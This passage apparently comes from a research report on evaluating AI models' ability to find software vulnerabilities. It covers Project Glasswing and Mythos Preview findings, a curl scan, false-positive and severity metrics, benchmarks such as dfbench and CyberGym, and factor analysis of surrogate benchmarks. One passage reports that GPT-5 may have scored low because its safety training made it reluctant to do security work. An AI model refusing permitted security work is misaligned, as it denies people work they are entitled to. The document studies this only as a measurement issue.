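Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, has produced the largest body of real findings. The number of published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations kept rising after May. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 of high or critical severity in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of roughly 490 before the model's announcement.

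May's total was 262% above the 2025 baseline, or 3.62 times as high. If findings grow in proportion to effort, 3.62 times as much searching with an unchanged model would produce the same rise. Effort did grow, since OpenAI started a similar programme in addition to Anthropic's credits. The monthly totals also include flaws found by people and other tools, and they exclude undisclosed flaws.

Firefox allows a somewhat closer comparison. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities, particularly as the earlier search should have removed some of the easier flaws. But Anthropic does not say whether the two searches had the same budget or harness.

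The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) says in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but he offers no comparison of his own. His complaint that Anthropic withholds the details is better supported, because outsiders can't calculate findings per dollar without knowing the spending.

The number of findings attributed to Glasswing depends on what one counts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidates on 2 November, while VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), these figures differ partly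 because outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, since partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix their own software silently.

### One scan of curl

The curl project is useful because its lead developer published what happened to each reported vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned about 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one, which was low-severity. Epoch AI counted the other four as false positives, though Stenberg describes one of them as an ordinary bug.

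Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He also pointed out that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Comparing totals therefore favors the earlier tools.

The scan also missed some of curl's flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort after the scan led to a release fixing 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview searched. Nine months without a reported vulnerability, the period dfbench relies on, would have been poor evidence that this code was free of vulnerabilities.

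### Yield, false reports and severity

A count of findings combines three quantities that a criterion should measure separately. Yield per dollar is the number of real flaws found divided by the cost of finding them. The false-positive rate, as people use the term here, is the share of reports that are wrong. Severity judgement is how well the agent's severity ratings match those of experts.

Suppose two scanners each use $10,000 of computing. Scanner A files 50 reports, of which 40 are real flaws, and Scanner B files 200, of which 60 are real. If each report costs $100 to review, the better scanner changes:

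| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 20% | 70% |
| Computing cost per real flaw | $250 | $167 |
| Cost per real flaw, including review | $375 | $500 |

Scanner B has the higher yield when only computing costs are counted, but Scanner A is cheaper once the cost of having someone read the reports is included. Neither result shows whether the scanners can distinguish harmless flaws from urgent ones.

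In HoF-Bench, four passes with GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 flaws for $128, while twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. Changing how the models were combined more than doubled the number of flaws found per dollar. On dfbench, stronger models tended to have higher recall but lower precision because they filed more reports. Gemini 3.6 Flash often stopped after one or two suspected flaws, which helped its precision.

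*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, dates expert-level correctness in autonomous discovery to August 2025, when an agent for Android apps confirmed 97% of the previously unknown flaws it reported. This percentage doesn't count the flaws an agent misses. An agent that reported only one flaw a year, correctly, would score 100%, so an agent can have a low false-positive rate and still miss almost every flaw.

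Anthropic defines its "true positive rate" as the share of reviewed findings that outside firms confirm as real, including duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix. In statistics, the term usually means recall. By 2 November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed findings, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). This rate shows that few of the reviewed findings were false, but it doesn't measure how many were new or important.

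The accuracy of Anthropic's open-source scanner on curl depended on whether all real problems counted or only vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports that 41 of its 45 findings (91%) identified real problems, though most were trivial. Of the 34 reports published when VulnCheck looked, curl had decided that 19 (56%) were not vulnerabilities.

Severity ratings need to be checked separately from whether a flaw is real. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 69% of the real flaws, as high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that high.

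This is much worse than the 89% agreement in Anthropic's earlier set of 198 reports. Selection probably explains part of the gap. If a company sends out the findings that its model rates highest, it also picks those that the model has overrated, so a second rating will tend to be lower. The figures don't compare Mythos Preview with older models, so Epoch AI could still be right that the newer model judges severity better.

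### The missing criterion

In June 2026, Epoch AI looked for an unsaturated benchmark of vulnerability discovery and found none. The closest it could name was a private Anthropic test that is based on OSS-Fuzz and also measures exploitation. In that test, Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Simpler tests no longer separated models. Every model that the security company Forescout tested in 2026 completed both of its basic vulnerability-research tasks.

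Later benchmarks have partly filled the gap. dfbench is the best candidate because it requires a broad search, has results for 20 models and appears to leave room for improvement. But outsiders can't inspect its private tasks, and depthfirst's own model is among those tested. GPT-5.4 left room for improvement on CyberGym-E2E, but Mythos 5 scored 80% on similar material, which suggests that the strongest models may have little room to improve on the benchmark's crash stage. CatastropheBench can't distinguish between models until some of them succeed.

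| Measure | Must the agent search the whole codebase? | Does an unlisted flaw count? | Models with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E | Yes | Yes, if it causes a crash | 7 |
| HoF-Bench | No | No | 10, none of them frontier models |
| BountyBench Detect | Yes | Only if it visibly damages the system | 6 in the original paper |
| dfbench | Yes | Not towards recall | 20 |
| SWE-Test's 12-hour search | Yes | Yes, including ordinary bugs | 5 |
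| CatastropheBench | Yes | Yes, with a working attack | None in the announcement |
| Glasswing | Varies by partner | Yes | No comparison at equal budgets |

An evaluator could get closer to a proper criterion by giving many models the same current software and the same budget, then having experts review all the reports together. Each model's score would be the share of all the confirmed flaws that it had found. The list of confirmed flaws would still be incomplete, as curl's was, but every model would be scored against it, and because the models would search at the same time, none could get to the easy flaws first. The method would be expensive, since the review alone would take 1,000 hours if 20 models filed 50 reports each and a report took an hour to assess.

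## How to test whether two benchmarks draw on the same ability

Suppose an evaluator has scored twenty models on a direct test of vulnerability discovery and on a cheap coding benchmark. Agreement between the two sets of scores is usually measured by their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the scores have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variance in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. A high correlation suggests that the coding benchmark is a good surrogate, but it doesn't establish that the two tests draw on the same ability. Models can rank in the same order on both without any shared skill, most often because newer models are better at nearly everything. To tell whether a shared skill explains the correlation, the evaluator needs some account of what produces the scores.

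### One ability behind two scores

The simplest account is the one-factor model, which puts a single ability behind every benchmark:

score = mean + loading × ability + error

The mean is the average score on that benchmark. Ability is how many standard deviations an AI model is above or below average, and a given model has the same ability on every benchmark. The loading is how much the score rises for each standard deviation of ability. The error is everything else that affects the score, including luck, quirks of the scoring and any skill that only this benchmark tests.

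Because benchmarks use different scales, analysts first standardize the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The loading then equals the correlation between the benchmark and the ability, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the ability explains. If the errors on benchmarks A and B are unrelated to the ability and to each other, only the ability can make the two scores rise and fall together, so

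correlation of A and B = loading of A × loading of B

Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a correlation of 0.72. A correlation of 0.72 does not reveal the loadings, though, because two loadings of about 0.85 would produce it too. With a third benchmark, C, there are three correlations for three unknown loadings, and

loading of A = √(r_AB × r_AC / r_BC)

where r_AB is the correlation of A with B.

### Adding a cyber-specific factor

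Security tasks may also share something that general ability does not explain, such as knowledge of typical flaws. The model can include this as a second term, a cyber-specific factor, which analysts define so that it is uncorrelated with the general one. Here are three tests with invented loadings:

| | General ability | Cyber-specific ability | Variance that neither explains |
|---|---|---|---|
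| Target: vulnerability discovery | 0.8 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Coding test | 0.95 | 0 | 10% |
| Security test | 0.7 | 0.5 | 26% |

With two factors, the correlation of two tests is the sum of the products for each factor:

- Target and coding test: 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76
- Target and security test: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.81
- Coding test and security test: 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665

The coding test contains no security at all, yet it tracks the target almost as well as the security test does. Alone it explains 0.76² = 58% of the target's variance, and the security test alone explains 66%. For the best weighted combination of the two, the share is

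(0.76² + 0.81² − 2 × 0.76 × 0.81 × 0.665) / (1 − 0.665²) = 74%

A second coding test just like the first would have raised the share from 58% to only 61%. Even a hundred such tests could not raise it above 64%, the square of the target's general loading, because they all measure the same thing. So the best test to add is often one that covers what the existing tests leave out, even if its correlation with the target is modest.

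In this example, the one-factor model also fits the three correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.96 for the target, 0.79 for the coding test and 0.84 for the security test. An evaluator with only these tests could wrongly conclude that a single ability explains all three correlations and that the coding test is the poorest measure of it. The evaluator can detect this error by adding a second coding test. If there were only one factor, the correlation between the two coding tests times the correlation between the target and the security test would equal the product of all four loadings. The correlation between one coding test and the target times the correlation between the other coding test and the security test would equal the same product. Here the results are 0.73 and 0.51, so one factor cannot be enough.

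### Factor analysis and principal components

Factor analysis applies this reasoning to many benchmarks at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the model as

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one AI model's scores, f the list of its abilities, L the table of loadings and e a separate error for each benchmark. The method looks for loadings that reproduce the correlations between benchmarks, and leaves whatever is peculiar to one benchmark in e.

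Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis, but it finds the weighted average of the benchmarks that captures as much of their total variance as possible, then a second that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Kearns points out that this amounts to the factor model with the error term e set to zero. If one benchmark's odd answer format lowers certain models' scores, factor analysis can attribute the effect to that benchmark's error, but principal component analysis has to include it in the components.

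The first principal component can overstate how much variance a shared ability explains. Suppose four benchmarks each load 0.7 on one ability. The ability explains 49% of their variance, but the first principal component captures 62%. It would capture 25% even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Published percentages also differ in their denominator, which can be either the total variance or only the common variance, the part that the factors together explain.

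Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data of the same size would. Kaiser's rule is looser and keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single benchmark has. The choice of rule can determine whether a study reports one ability or several.

### How strong the general factor is

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors but found a lot of overlap between benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three correlated factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto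 (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to 77 models from 21 families. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They also used weaker models and simple question-and-answer benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. Simple tests can therefore sometimes predict performance on much more complicated tasks, which is encouraging for surrogates.

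Later work covers newer models and harder benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every loading was above 0.76. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench loaded at 0.926 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 0.943. Multiplying these loadings gives an expected correlation of 0.87 between the two. Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at a command line, loaded at 0.834.

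None of the ten benchmarks tests security, so the analysis cannot show whether a cyber-specific factor exists. The choice of benchmarks also partly explains why the general factor is so strong. Haznitrama and colleagues built a separate test from visual pattern puzzles, and scores on it were almost unrelated to the average of standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09, based on at most ten models). Including several tests like that one would have weakened the general factor.

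Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used Kaiser's rule and kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance, so part of the difference from a one-factor result comes from how they chose the number of factors. The factors did not always match a test's apparent subject. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering benchmarks, but GPQA fell under a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under one for understanding long documents. A benchmark's label, including "security", is therefore weak evidence of what it measures.

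Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks from a set of roughly fifteen in four categories (maths, coding, reasoning and other). The median rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If every benchmark had the same loadings, the general loading would be about 0.82, the square root of 0.68, and the category loading about 0.33, the square root of the 0.11 difference. This rough conversion suggests that the cyber-specific loadings of 0.5 in the worked example may be too high.

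Some pairs in this comparison had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs varies less than a single correlation, but the pairs reuse the same models, so they aren't independent.

### What release dates do to a correlation

Suppose five old models and five new ones are tested on two benchmarks. On each benchmark, the old models average 20 points and the new ones 80, and scores within each generation vary by about 10 points for reasons unrelated to those on the other benchmark. The two benchmarks will correlate at about 0.9, but knowing which new model is best on one doesn't help predict which is best on the other.

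Real data have this problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover a long period. Its scores for METR's test of how long a task a model can complete run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

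The standard correction is to fit a line predicting each benchmark from release date, subtract the prediction, and correlate what remains. A model's leftover score shows whether it did better or worse than expected for its age. The same result comes from a formula. If r_AB is the original correlation and r_A and r_B are the correlations of each benchmark with release date, then

adjusted correlation = (r_AB − r_A × r_B) / √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²))

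The coding test and the target from the worked example correlate at 0.76. Adjusting for release date lowers that correlation to 0.53 if each correlates with release date at 0.7, and to 0.33 if each correlates with it at 0.8.

Two studies have made this correction. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers five general benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covers twelve from a public leaderboard. Kearns did something similar for model size.

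| | AI models | Adjusted for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer: first component, share of total variance | 19 | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu: first factor, share of common variance | 96 | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns: average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks | 4,395 | Number of parameters | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In all three studies, much of the overlap remains after the correction, so the general factor reflects more than which models are newer or bigger. The size of the correction's effect is less certain. The 95% interval for Zhu's drop of 14.9 points runs from a rise of 5.3 to a fall of 32.7, and the drop was 24.1 points when he kept only one version of each model. A straight line may also fit progress badly. If scores jumped in 2024, models from before and after the jump will still differ in the same way across benchmarks after the line is subtracted.

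Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters. In his first analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. His preferred analysis includes size and transforms the scores to allow for guessing and ceilings, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But when he applied the transformation without including size, the split was almost identical, at 41% and 37%. The transformation, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the differences in the original factor. And if larger models really are more able, a factor that tracks size still measures ability.

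The same objection applies to adjusting for release date. Zhu notes that later models have better data and training, so the adjustment removes real improvement along with any correlation that comes only from timing. Whether to adjust depends on how the correlation will be used. An evaluator choosing between models from the same month needs the adjusted correlation. For an early warning about the next generation, the shared upward trend is useful information, as long as there is reason to expect coding and vulnerability discovery to keep rising together.

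### Comparing models of the same age

An evaluator can also avoid the trend by comparing only models from a short period. Krakauer did this for four periods between 2019 and 2025, using four benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance was 79%, 92%, 80%, and then 64% once reasoning models arrived. He reads the fall as a sign of growing specialization, but the periods contain only 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. With four models, three components always account for all the variance, so the largest must account for at least a third of it even if the scores are random, and with three models the minimum is half. He acknowledges that he has too little data to confirm a second factor.

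*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) provides better evidence on recent models. Among 44 newer systems, scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. So benchmarks still agree about recent models, but a ranking based on other tests would get about one pair in six wrong. The paper also predicted scores from two general factors. Adding a language model's guess about how each system would do cut the squared error by 42%, so the two factors had missed a lot of predictable detail.

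Two benchmarks should correlate less within a generation of models than across all models, even if they measure the same ability, because models within a generation are more alike. Suppose the coding test and the target correlate at 0.76 across all models, and recent models' scores on the coding test are half as spread out. With the same underlying relation, the correlation among recent models would be about 0.50.

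Saturation greatly weakens the correlation between two benchmarks, because most of the remaining differences between models then come from luck or faulty questions. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, an old coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, and suggests that the two skills are nearly independent. But models recent enough to have MMLU-Pro scores were probably already close to HumanEval's ceiling. An evaluator should check that neither benchmark is saturated before concluding that they measure different things.

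A very hard criterion can make two benchmarks seem less related than they are. If a model solves 12.5% of 40 tasks, as the best agent did on BountyBench, chance alone moves its score by about 5 percentage points. If the models' true success rates vary by only 6 points, a true correlation of 0.76 would appear as about 0.57. More tasks or more attempts per task would reduce this noise, but adding models would only give a more precise estimate of the understated correlation.

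### How many models are enough?

Few results are published for security benchmarks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of risk estimation, found published success rates for only 10 agents on BountyBench and 23 on CyberGym. With a sample size of 10, an observed correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.94. The interval is 0.51 to 0.89 with a sample size of 23, and still 0.66 to 0.83 even with 96.

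These intervals make some questions impractical to answer. In the worked example, the security test correlates with the target at 0.81 and the coding test at 0.76. An evaluator would need roughly 600 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It is far more practical to test whether the security test predicts anything about the target that the coding test doesn't. After subtracting what the coding test predicts, the target and the security test still correlate at 0.63. If the security test had no cyber-specific loading, this correlation would be 0.11 rather than zero, because the coding test measures general ability imperfectly. About two dozen models would usually be enough to distinguish 0.63 from 0.11.

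Those calculations assume that each model is independent evidence, but most aren't. Companies build new models from old ones, reuse training data and sell the same model at several levels of effort. Zhu's leaderboard had 548 entries, many of them the same model at different settings. According to Kearns, an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. If an evaluator has 30 models, six from each of five companies, and models from the same company correlate at 0.5, the 30 carry about as much information as nine independent models. It helps to keep one version of each model and to repeat the analysis with each company left out in turn. If the correlation between the benchmarks drops sharply without one company, that company's models accounted for most of it.

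Small samples also make it easy to miss a second factor. Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and software tool use, measure something that academic tests do not. He found no separate factor using parallel analysis. He then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its interval excluded zero. It is not evidence of a special economic ability, because it also appeared for most of the non-economic benchmarks and disappeared when he used prediction methods based on decision trees.

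An evaluator looking for a cyber-specific factor could easily get the same pair of results. With 96 models and twelve benchmarks, parallel analysis would have kept a second factor only if it accounted for more variance than about one and a half whole benchmarks. Two or three security tests in a large battery could share a real skill and still fall short. Hiding the target's scores and checking whether security tests improve the prediction is the more useful test, since prediction is what a surrogate is for. (Whether the remaining errors are small enough to set a threshold is a separate matter.)

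### Why a correlation does not prove shared skill

Even across many independent models of the same age, two benchmarks can correlate because something else affects both scores. A company with more money may buy better coding data and better security data. Its models will then do well on both kinds of test even if neither skill helps the other. The correlation would last only as long as companies kept buying both kinds of data.

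A general factor does not require a general ability. Krakauer recalls that Thomson raised this objection about human intelligence tests in 1916. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 80 of them at random, two tests will share about 64 skills. Their scores will then correlate at about 0.8, and factor analysis will produce one strong factor that reflects only this overlap.

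The difference matters when developers start to train for the surrogate. If coding and vulnerability discovery depend on one ability, a model that gets better at coding must also get better at finding flaws. If they only overlap, a developer could improve the 16 skills that only the coding test uses. The coding score would then rise, and an evaluator relying on last year's correlation would wrongly expect discovery to have improved too. Training the skills that only discovery uses would be worse, because the model would get better at finding flaws without any rise in the surrogate score.

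The factor model also adds abilities together, whereas the chance of completing a real search is the product of the chances of completing each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which suits the factor model better, but a success rate of zero has no logarithm. The fit is therefore likely to be worst for models that are just about to acquire the capability, which are the ones an early warning is meant to identify.

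### Changing one skill and watching the other

Researchers can avoid some of these problems with an experiment. They train one model on a single family of tasks and check whether its scores on another family change. Release date, company and model size stay the same, so they cannot explain the result.

The results for coding and security are mixed. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, which has extra training in software engineering, on capture-the-flag tasks. The model scored below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model without that training, on every benchmark. The paper concludes that skills for debugging and completing code do not transfer to security. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) also describes code-centred training as transferring poorly.

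That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The software-engineering models often failed to follow instructions, which suggests that narrow training had made them worse at any unfamiliar task. A model can be better at reading code and still fail because it no longer answers in the required format. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the software-engineering model was built on the coding version of Qwen2.5 and the paper compares it with the general version.

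*Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares models that share a starting point or a training family. The effect of extra coding training on capture-the-flag performance ranged from substantial harm to clear improvement. The paper attributes this variation to whether the coding data also teach the reasoning that security tasks need. This seems plausible, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had classified the data before seeing the scores. Either way, knowing only that a model had more coding training is not enough to predict how its security performance will change.

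Skills can also transfer between tasks that look less alike than coding and security do. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) trained a model on long office tasks that involved no software engineering. The model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on new office tasks and from 22.2% to 31.8% on Toolathlon, a test of long jobs that need many different tools. It also improved on SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. The training must have improved something that helps in both kinds of work, perhaps keeping track of a long task or recovering from mistakes. Vulnerability discovery needs those skills too, so this result gives some reason to include long, non-security tasks among the surrogates.

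Specialized security training can test for a cyber-specific factor. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) states that its eight-billion-parameter model competes with much larger models on security benchmarks. If specialized training can make a small model match a large one on these benchmarks, they must draw on something besides general ability. But that could be memorized facts about known flaws, which are a small part of what it takes to find a new one.

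All these experiments measured effects on other surrogates, not on the discovery of unknown flaws. In a more direct experiment, researchers would train three copies of one model for the same number of steps: one on ordinary coding, one on security tasks, and one on unrelated work with the same tools and format. These copies, and one without the extra training, would then search the same software with the same budget. The copy trained on unrelated work is needed because practice with the tools alone might help an agent find more flaws. If the coding copy found more flaws than that one, the gain would have come from coding. If the coding copy improved only on coding benchmarks, evaluators would know that a developer can raise surrogate scores without improving the model's ability to find unknown flaws.

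## Code understanding and security knowledge as surrogates

Until someone runs that experiment, evaluators have to judge a cheap test by which steps of a vulnerability search it exercises and by any published results linking its scores to security work. Four kinds of test are especially cheap to run and involve little or no attacking: predicting what code does, repairing software, labelling code as vulnerable or safe, and answering questions about security.

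### Predicting what code does

In a code-prediction test, a model is given a short piece of code and an input, and must predict the output without running the code. In some versions, the model is given the output instead and must find an input that would produce it. Both versions exercise the model's ability to trace data through code, and the second also exercises its ability to construct an input.

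Neither requires the model to suspect a flaw. For the address book, a forward question would be how many bytes `copy_text` writes when given a 32-byte name. A model that answers 33 has understood the code, but it was given the one length that matters, which it would have to think of trying if it were searching for the flaw.

There is slight evidence that scores on the backward version correlate with discovery. SWE-Test's surrogate task, which is of this kind, ranked five models in nearly the same order as their counts of confirmed bugs.

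A forward puzzle gave a less encouraging result. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, tested more than 25 models on a short Java program that seems to put a user's text into a database query, a classic flaw. The program makes a list of the word "safe", the user's text and the word "moresafe". It deletes the first item, then sends the item at position 1 to the database. Positions count from 0, so that item is always "moresafe" and the program is safe.

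OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20b solved this puzzle, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong. Yet of the eight models Fort tested on both the puzzle and the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, only GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the flaw. One puzzle can't establish much, and this one also mixes two skills, tracing data through code and judging whether the program is vulnerable. According to Fort's notes, GPT-OSS-120b reasoned through the list but still called the program critically vulnerable. A question asking only which word reaches the database would have tested tracing separately.

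### Repairing real software

SWE-bench gives an agent a real Python project and an issue report, then runs the project's tests to check whether the agent's change fixed the issue. Successors such as SWE-Bench Pro use the same format. The agent has to navigate unfamiliar code, trace values through it and get the software running, so these benchmarks test more of the skills used in a vulnerability search than code prediction does.

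They don't test whether an agent would suspect a problem on its own, because the report establishes that there is one. The report often hints at the location too, and some benchmark developers filter out reports that would make the search trivial. The agent also knows when it has finished, whereas someone looking for unknown flaws does not.

Security code is scarce in SWE-bench as well. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) compared the benchmark's tasks with concepts extracted from inside a small language model. Web development and plotting were among the best-covered topics, while compilation and computer security were among the worst-covered. None of SWE-bench's twelve projects is a compiler or a security project.

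In the training experiments described earlier, extra coding practice sometimes improved security performance and sometimes reduced it. In the worst case, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for software engineering solved none of the capture-the-flag tasks in *Cyber-Zero*.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, go further and state that software-engineering ability is not a reliable proxy for cybersecurity performance. Their benchmark, VLoc Bench, gives an agent a real project and a general description of a type of weakness, and asks which files contain it. The score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

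F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CodeScout-14B, which specializes in finding the files behind ordinary software problems, scored 0.044. Antares-1B, a much smaller model that specializes in locating vulnerabilities, scored 0.209. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.229. At least for CodeScout-14B, skill at searching code for ordinary bugs did not transfer well to locating vulnerabilities.

GPT-5's result is a weaker part of Priyanshu and colleagues' case. GPT-5 scored 0.048, half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini, and they suggest that its safety training made it more reluctant to do security work. If so, the low score reflects willingness rather than ability. An evaluator comparing coding and security scores should count refusals separately or use a version of the model without the safety training.

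### Labelling a function as vulnerable or safe

A function-labelling test shows a model one function and asks whether it contains a vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals, and found that 88% defined the task this way. The test exercises a model's ability to suspect a flaw and, to some extent, to read code. The model doesn't have to choose the function, follow data beyond it, construct an input or run anything.

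Reading a single function often isn't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. `copy_text` is harmless if every caller leaves room for one extra byte, but `load_name` doesn't. Changing 32 to 31 in `load_name`'s check would make the program safe without any change to `copy_text`.

Risse and colleagues tested how often a function's vulnerability depends on code outside it. They took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, and two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours checking the labels. Only 151 of the 300 functions contained the flaw, and in every one of those cases the reviewers needed information from outside the function to tell. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, they could also invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

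The 151 out of 151 result is partly due to how Risse and colleagues counted. When a fix could have gone in either the calling function or the called one, they treated only the called function as vulnerable, which favours functions whose safety depends on what their callers pass to them. A reviewer who can't be certain about a function may also guess well. But published models did much better on one of these datasets than good guessing would explain, so Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the word counts of each function.

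| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from calling everything vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A model that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share labelled vulnerable, which together give the last column. On BigVul, surface cues are enough for a high score. On Devign, flagging everything beats word counts and nearly matches the best published result, so F1 there is weak evidence of any model's ability. Word counts were almost useless on DiverseVul. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that the BigVul result proves only that a model could succeed through surface cues, not that the published models did.

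The wrong labels are stronger evidence against those models. In the BigVul sample, only 39 of the 100 functions labelled vulnerable were vulnerable. A perfect detector would flag those 39 and ignore the other 61, so its recall against the labels would be 39% and its F1 at most 0.56. To reach an F1 of 0.96, a model has to flag at least 92 of the 100, including 53 or more that aren't vulnerable. If the sample is representative, the leading model on BigVul scores far higher than a perfect detector would, so its score can't measure how well it finds vulnerabilities.

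Newer benchmarks supply more code and require more than a label. *ChainVul* (2026) points out that some still provide only the functions that the fix changed, while others add functions by simple rules, such as following function calls, without checking what the flaw depends on. Some count a detection when the model names the right category of flaw, so a model can get credit even if it points to the wrong defect.

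The benchmark in *DREA* (2026) guards against this by using 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python code, each linked to its complete project, and checking whether the model's explanation matches the documented flaw. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to locate, to within five lines, both where an outsider's data enters and where it does damage. On the 31 hardest cases, nine combinations of model and harness each found between 2 and 7. But the agent receives the title and description of the published flaw, so VulnGym tests whether it can locate a known flaw.

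### Recognizing a flaw and searching for one

Recognition means identifying what is wrong with code that someone has already selected, while search also includes selecting the code. AISLE based its claim about small open models on Fort's experiments, which tested only recognition.

Fort gave eight models the one vulnerable function from the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured most prominently, and told them that it handled network data and that a particular length came from the sender. Each model answered a single request without tools, and all eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and Qwen3 32B described that code as "robust", even though Fort gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of the hints in his prompts.

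The only safe code in the original tests was the Java puzzle. A model that called every function vulnerable would therefore have scored perfectly on the FreeBSD test. Soon after publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and extended it to six models, with three attempts per model at each version. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 attempts but correctly identified the repaired version as safe in only 6 of 18.

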